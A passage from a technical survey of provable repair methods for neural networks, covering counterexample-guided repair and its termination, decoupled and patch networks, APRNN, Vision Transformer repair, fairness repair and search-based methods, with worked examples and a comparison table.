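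The run stalled on ordinary verification. Checking the property on the whole region involves all 300 ReLUs, whichever layer the repair changes, while finding small changes to an output layer is comparatively easy. The third network was correct on the listed inputs, but nobody knew whether it satisfied the property elsewhere. The size of the third modification is still a lower bound on the size of any output-layer repair for the whole region.

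### Whether the loop always ends

Even if verification were instant, the loop might keep finding counterexamples forever. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied when this can happen. They treat repair as an optimization problem with one constraint for each of the infinitely many inputs in the region. Each round of the loop adds one of these constraints.

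The analysis first assumes that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the input that violates the property by the largest amount. The loop then always ends for linear models with a linear requirement on a bounded region with flat sides, because the worst violation is at a corner of the region and there are only finitely many corners. Once the verifier returns a corner that is already on the list, the current model must satisfy the property, because the last repair corrected that corner. Almost the same proof works for a single ReLU neuron on a box-shaped region, since its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases.

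With an unbounded region, the loop can run forever. In one of the paper's examples, a single adjustable number θ must satisfy ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real x, while keeping ReLU(−θ) as small as possible. The answer is θ = −1. The loop starts with a θ of at least 0 and finds a worst counterexample x at or above θ. Correcting it while keeping ReLU(−θ) at 0 requires raising θ to at least x + 1. The new θ has a still larger counterexample, so θ keeps moving away from −1.

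For neural networks on bounded regions, as in the ACAS Xu properties, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends. The argument about corners fails because the worst counterexample may lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. The example above doesn't apply either, because its counterexamples grow without bound, which is impossible in a bounded region.

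Most verifiers, including Marabou, stop at the first counterexample they find, which need not be the worst. The correction loop can then run forever, even for a linear model. Suppose θ − x ≥ 0 must hold for every x between 0 and 1, with |θ| as small as possible. The answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, the verifier might return x = 1/6, and the smallest correction is θ = 1/6. It might then return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each x is a counterexample because it is larger than the current θ, but θ never reaches 1/2. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample would choose x = 1, and the loop would end after one correction.

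Requiring a margin prevents this. Suppose each correction must make θ − x at least 0.1 on the listed inputs, while the verifier still searches only for values below 0. Every counterexample then raises θ by more than 0.1, so the loop ends within ten rounds with θ between 1 and 1.1.

A similar argument works for ReLU networks on bounded regions if some allowed repair satisfies the property with the margin everywhere. The size of that repair limits how far the weights can move, and therefore how quickly the outputs can vary with the input. Each new counterexample must then lie at least a fixed distance from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. But their number may be enormous, and the final change may be slightly larger than the smallest repair without a margin.

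In practice, verifiers that stop early work well. Boetius and colleagues tried to repair 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated a different safety property, with a limit of three hours for each. All the repairs succeeded when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, but only 82.5 percent did when it searched for the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than this saved. The failed repairs either ran out of time or could not correct the counterexamples already found, and they showed no sign of an endless loop.

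Boetius and colleagues used another verifier and corrected the counterexamples by retraining all layers with a penalty for violations, so their successes don't show that the 2020 run would have finished with more time. The repaired networks typically agreed with the originals on 99.6 percent of a large grid of inputs, but the changes were not provably minimal. The proof of minimality requires the smallest change in every round, which retraining doesn't guarantee.

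The question about bounded regions still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of ending. In November 2026, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, still cited the 2023 work when noting that repair by fine-tuning lacks such a guarantee. They prove that their own repair procedure ends, but for controllers that divide the possible situations into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. These controllers have finitely many possible repairs because each cell has a finite set of actions to choose from, whereas the weights of an ordinary network can vary continuously.

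## Later repair methods and what they gave up

Repairing an inner layer is hard because its weights determine both which neurons are active and what values the active neurons pass on. Later methods simplify the problem by separating these two effects, by holding constant which neurons are active, or by adding new weights and leaving the old ones unchanged. Most of these methods do not find the smallest change to the original network.

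### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the weights. The first copy determines which ReLUs are active for a given input, and the second computes the outputs. A neuron in the second copy passes on its weighted sum if its counterpart in the first copy is active, and gives 0 otherwise. The copies start out identical, so this decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. A repair changes one layer of the second copy. Because this can't activate or deactivate any neuron, the outputs depend linearly on the weight changes, and a linear program can find the smallest L1 or L∞ change to any layer.

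For the input (3, 4) in the small network, the first copy makes h₁ inactive and h₂ active. If the hidden layer of the second copy may change, h₁ stays at 0 and h₂ becomes 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2, which may now be negative. The network chooses label 1 when h₂ is negative, because y₁ = −h₂ and y₂ = h₂. An L∞ change of just over 2/7 is therefore enough, whereas the ordinary network needs more than 5/7.

But this is the minimum for a decoupled network. In the ordinary network, the same new weights would only produce a tie. A repaired decoupled network can also have sudden jumps in its outputs, which an ordinary ReLU network never has. With w₂ = w₄ = −0.3, for example, y₁ drops from about 1.8 to 0 as the input crosses the point (2, 4), because h₂ switches off there.

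Some repairs become impossible. At (1, 4), both hidden neurons are inactive, so no change to the second copy can make label 1 win, although an L∞ change of more than 7/5 to the hidden layer of the ordinary network would.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image network with 727,626 parameters, which they limited to nine labels. They used 752 photographs of a kind that image networks often mislabel, and SqueezeNet labeled 18.6 percent of them correctly. After a repair that changed one layer and took eight and a half minutes, it labeled all 752 correctly. The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Such a loss on other inputs is called drawdown. Two fine-tuning runs had drawdowns of 13.4 and 15.4 points and took more than an hour each.

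The eight and a half minutes cover only the layer with the lowest drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that layer by trying all ten layers their method could be applied to, one after another, which took just over four hours. The linear program proved that no repair existed for two of the layers, and the attempt on one other layer timed out.

### From points to regions

Decoupling also makes it possible to repair infinitely many inputs at once. A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions. Within each region, every ReLU keeps the same state, so the outputs are linear. Repairing the second copy doesn't move these regions. If the outputs at all the corners of a region satisfy a linear requirement, the outputs everywhere else in the region do too, so the linear program only has to constrain the outputs at the corners.

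Suppose the small network must satisfy y₁ ≥ y₂ whenever x₂ = 4 and x₁ is between 1 and 3. The second hidden neuron switches on at x₁ = 2, so this line segment has two linear pieces, with endpoints at x₁ = 1, 2 and 3. The program checks x₁ = 2 once for each piece, because the outputs may jump there. On the left piece, y₁ and y₂ are already equal. The right piece requires 2w₂ + 4w₄ ≤ 0 at x₁ = 2 and 3w₂ + 4w₄ ≤ −2 at x₁ = 3. The smallest L∞ change that repairs the whole segment is 2/7, the same as for repairing (3, 4) alone.

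The difficulty is that the number of regions typically grows like mⁿ for a network with m neurons and an n-dimensional set of inputs, and in the worst case is exponential in the size of the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list the regions along lines in large networks and on planes in medium-sized ones, but not in higher dimensions.

In one test, they repaired a digit classifier along 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it. The repair guaranteed the right label for every amount of fog in between. Accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits rose from 19.5 to 62.4 percent, with a drawdown of 2.4 points. The better of two fine-tuning runs reached 79.5 percent with a drawdown of 3.2 points, but gave no guarantee for the points between its samples.

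For ACAS Xu, the property concerned a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of it, which took 21 seconds. The property allows either of two advisories, which a linear program can't express, so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network preferred. The repaired network was provably correct on the slices, but 290 of 5,466 counterexamples elsewhere remained, so the property still failed on the full region. Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their repair time with the several days the 2020 run took, but that run was trying to verify the whole five-dimensional region.

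### Patch networks

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) object to measuring a repair by its weight changes, since changing even one weight can affect the outputs for many other inputs, as it did in the small network. Their tool, REASSURE, keeps the original network and adds the output of a small patch network to the original's output.

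The patch first needs a correction p(x), a linear function that makes the outputs acceptable throughout the linear region around the faulty input. A linear program finds the correction whose largest value in the region is smallest. The patch also needs a switch g(x), which equals 1 in the region and falls to 0 just outside it. With a constant K at least as large as |p(x)| for every possible input, the patch for each output is

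ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K).

Inside the region, this equals ReLU(p(x)) − ReLU(−p(x)), which is p(x). Where g is 0, both terms are 0, so the original output is unchanged.

Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, the patch has no effect on linear regions that don't touch the repaired one, and neighboring regions that met the requirement still meet it. They do not specify how steep g must be. The largest change in the outputs is also as small as possible among repairs that are linear on the repaired region.

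The repair applies to the whole linear region, which may include inputs that should keep their labels. In the small network, the region around (3, 4) is the wedge between the lines x₂ = x₁/2 and x₂ = 2x₁. It also contains (2, 3), which should keep label 2. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that when two inputs in one region have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict.

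Fu and Li compared their method, REASSURE, with the 2020 method on the same watermarked digit classifier. REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks without changing the classifier's accuracy of 96.8 percent, whereas the 2020 method had reduced accuracy to about 5 percent. The watermarks therefore offer little protection against a thief who knows the secret inputs and can add to the network.

Someone who steals a network and wants to change its answers on known inputs could use a lookup table instead of a patch network. The table stores the right answers for those inputs and leaves the network to handle everything else. Tao and colleagues compared such a table with REASSURE, which adds patch networks. When they repaired 100 foggy digits, neither method had any drawdown, but neither improved accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits. REASSURE repairs the linear region around each listed input, and in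 a network with 784 inputs these regions are probably so small that they rarely contain another test image. The main reason to change the weights instead is that this can also correct similar inputs, but the proofs cover only the listed inputs.

Patches work better when the faulty regions are large and few. On a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 percent. A decoupled repair lowered accuracy to 85.6 percent. REASSURE added an average of 66 parameters per region, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that started with about 3,000.

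The parameters and running time that REASSURE adds grow quickly with the size of the network. When Tao and colleagues used it to patch 500 regions of a nine-layer digit classifier, the number of parameters rose from 150,210 to 318 million, and classifying one image took a minute. Fu and Li suggest starting the patch at a later layer, which needs far fewer parameters. The patch is then local only in terms of that layer's values, so it may affect very different inputs that produce similar values there.

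### Fixing the states in an ordinary network

Tao and colleagues' own tool, APRNN, changes only the parameters of an ordinary network. For each listed input, it sets in advance whether each ReLU should be active or inactive, and adds these choices to the linear program as constraints. It can change one layer's weights and the biases of that layer and all later ones, because this creates no products of unknowns.

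In the small network, suppose APRNN keeps h₁ inactive and h₂ active at (3, 4). Without biases, h₂ can't fall below 0, so the best result is a tie. With biases, an L∞ change of just over 2/9 makes label 1 win. Lowering h₂'s two weights and its bias by exactly 2/9 reduces h₂ from 2 to 2/9, and output biases of 2/9 and −2/9 then produce a tie. If APRNN makes h₁ active and h₂ inactive and uses no biases, the answer is again 5/7.

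The result therefore depends on the chosen states. If the program has no solution, no repair exists for those states, but one may exist for others. APRNN also minimizes a combination of parameter changes and output changes, so it may not find the smallest weight change even for the chosen states.

Repairing a region takes an extra step, because a ReLU may change state between the corners. Tao and colleagues describe a one-input network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two ends leaves an output of 0.532 at an input of 2. APRNN first changes the weights so that every ReLU keeps the same state throughout the region, and then repairs the corners.

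APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners and the size of the network. It does not need to list the original linear regions, so it can handle five-dimensional regions, where a box has 32 corners. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is far too many.

Sotoudeh and Thakur had repaired an ACAS Xu network on slices. Using APRNN, Tao and colleagues divided the input regions of five safety properties into 27,600 pieces and repaired the same network on all of them in 102 seconds. But nobody knows how much larger this repair is than the smallest possible one. The repair may also have removed useful detail from the network's behavior, since each ReLU can switch only at the boundaries between pieces.

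Repairing only the faulty parts of a region can create new faults elsewhere. In another test, Tao and colleagues repaired 24 small boxes that contained violations in 56 seconds. The repair also corrected all 169,625 other violations they checked. But the network became unsafe at 0.6 percent of the roughly 284 million points where it had been safe.

APRNN also works on much larger networks if the list of inputs is short. It corrected 50 mislabeled photographs in ResNet152, which has 60 million parameters, in 49 minutes with a drawdown of 1.3 points, while the decoupled method ran out of memory.

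### Transformers and larger regions

Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, use internal operations that these methods can't handle. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur therefore change only the output layer, as Goldberger and colleagues did. To save memory, they change only the weights in that layer that lead to labels on the repair list. They also require the correct label's new output to exceed every output of the original network, so that no label whose weights are unchanged can score higher.

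If the listed images cover only four of the 1,000 labels, the method has to solve for just 0.4 percent of the unknowns. For 700 images, it cut the repair time from almost eight hours to just over four minutes. In the largest test, it corrected 10,000 images in 52 minutes with a drawdown of 0.02 points, and accuracy on similar images rose by about 32 points.

The change is no longer the smallest possible for the output layer. At (3, 4) in the small network, only the weights that lead to y₁ may now change, and y₁ must exceed 2. This takes an L∞ change of more than 2, compared with just over 1 when the weights to both outputs could change.

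The low drawdown also seems to depend on the type of network. Correcting 2,000 images this way lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 11.3 points, and Nawas and colleagues don't know why transformers do better.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) handles regions with too many corners by replacing the exact behavior of each ReLU with linear bounds. The bounds cover every input in the region and contain the new weights as unknowns. If the bounds on the outputs satisfy the property, so does the network. A linear program can find the new weights, but it may miss smaller repairs because the bounds can be wider than the true range of outputs.

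Tao and Thakur's tool, PREPARED, repaired networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks within 45 seconds. They also used it to make image classifiers and BERT, a language model, provably robust to small changes to given inputs.

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), a follow-up, enforces limits on gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects an output. Tao and Thakur tried the method on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, showing that provable editing can be applied to modern language models for some properties. However, a limit on gradients doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

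### Fairness repair

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as credit decisions. For each person in a given list, its tool, ProF, considers all variants that differ in protected attributes such as gender or age. Users can also allow small differences in other attributes. The repaired network must make the same decision for all variants of a person.

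ProF first computes intervals that contain the last hidden layer's values for all variants, and trains the earlier layers to narrow these intervals. It then chooses new output weights by solving a mixed-integer linear program.

Intervals alone would be too crude for the second step because they do not capture how neurons depend on one another. In the small network, y₁ + y₂ is always 0. But for inputs within 0.5 of (3, 4), y₁ ranges from −3.5 to −0.5 and y₂ from 0.5 to 3.5, so the intervals allow any sum from −3 to 3. ProF therefore uses symbolic bounds, which are formulas that preserve some of these dependencies.

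The guarantee covers only the variants of the listed people. In tests on four full datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 96 percent, compared with 71 percent for the best rival method.

### Search without proof

Other methods look for a good repair without proving that it works. *VeRe* (2024) uses linear bounds like those in verification to estimate which neurons matter most for a repair, and then optimizes their parameters, but using these bounds to guide the search doesn't by itself prove that the result is correct.

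Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate how much each layer and neuron contributes to the faulty outputs. An evolutionary algorithm then tries different weights for those that contribute most. The method doesn't depend on ReLUs or on a linear requirement, so the same procedure can remove backdoors, reduce unfairness and defend against manipulated inputs. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2 percent. But to find the neurons responsible for a backdoor, the method compares the faulty network with a clean one, which many users won't have.

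### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in which inputs their guarantees cover and whether they find a smallest change:

| Approach | Source | Guarantee covers | Smallest change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier and binary search | Goldberger and colleagues | Listed inputs | Yes, for one layer |
| Decoupled network | Sotoudeh and Thakur | Listed inputs, lines and planes | Yes, for one layer of the second copy |
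| Patch network | Fu and Li | Linear regions around listed inputs | In the outputs, not the weights |
| Fixed ReLU states | Tao and colleagues | Listed inputs and regions with few corners | No |
| Reduced output-layer program | Nawas and colleagues | Listed inputs | No |
| Linear bounds | Tao and Thakur | Whole regions | No |
| Fairness bounds | Ma and colleagues | All variants of listed people | No |
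| Evolutionary search | Sun and colleagues | Nothing | No |

Finding the smallest change to an ordinary network, for example to measure a watermark's resilience, still requires the 2020 method. A linear program is enough for changes to the output layer, even in large networks, but changing inner layers is practical only in small ones.

An engineer who wants to correct a list of mislabeled images usually cares more about drawdown and the effect on similar images than about the size of the weight change. The reduced output-layer program is a good first choice for a Vision Transformer, and APRNN is a good first choice for a convolutional network such as ResNet152. If only the outputs for the listed images may change, a lookup table is simpler than either.

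For a safety property on a region with few dimensions, APRNN can prove the result if the user can divide the region into pieces with few corners. PREPARED is better suited to small changes in many pixels at once. When a property has no linear form or the network is too large for these programs, search may be the only option. A verifier can check the repaired network if it is small enough, but the user has to rely on tests for larger ones.
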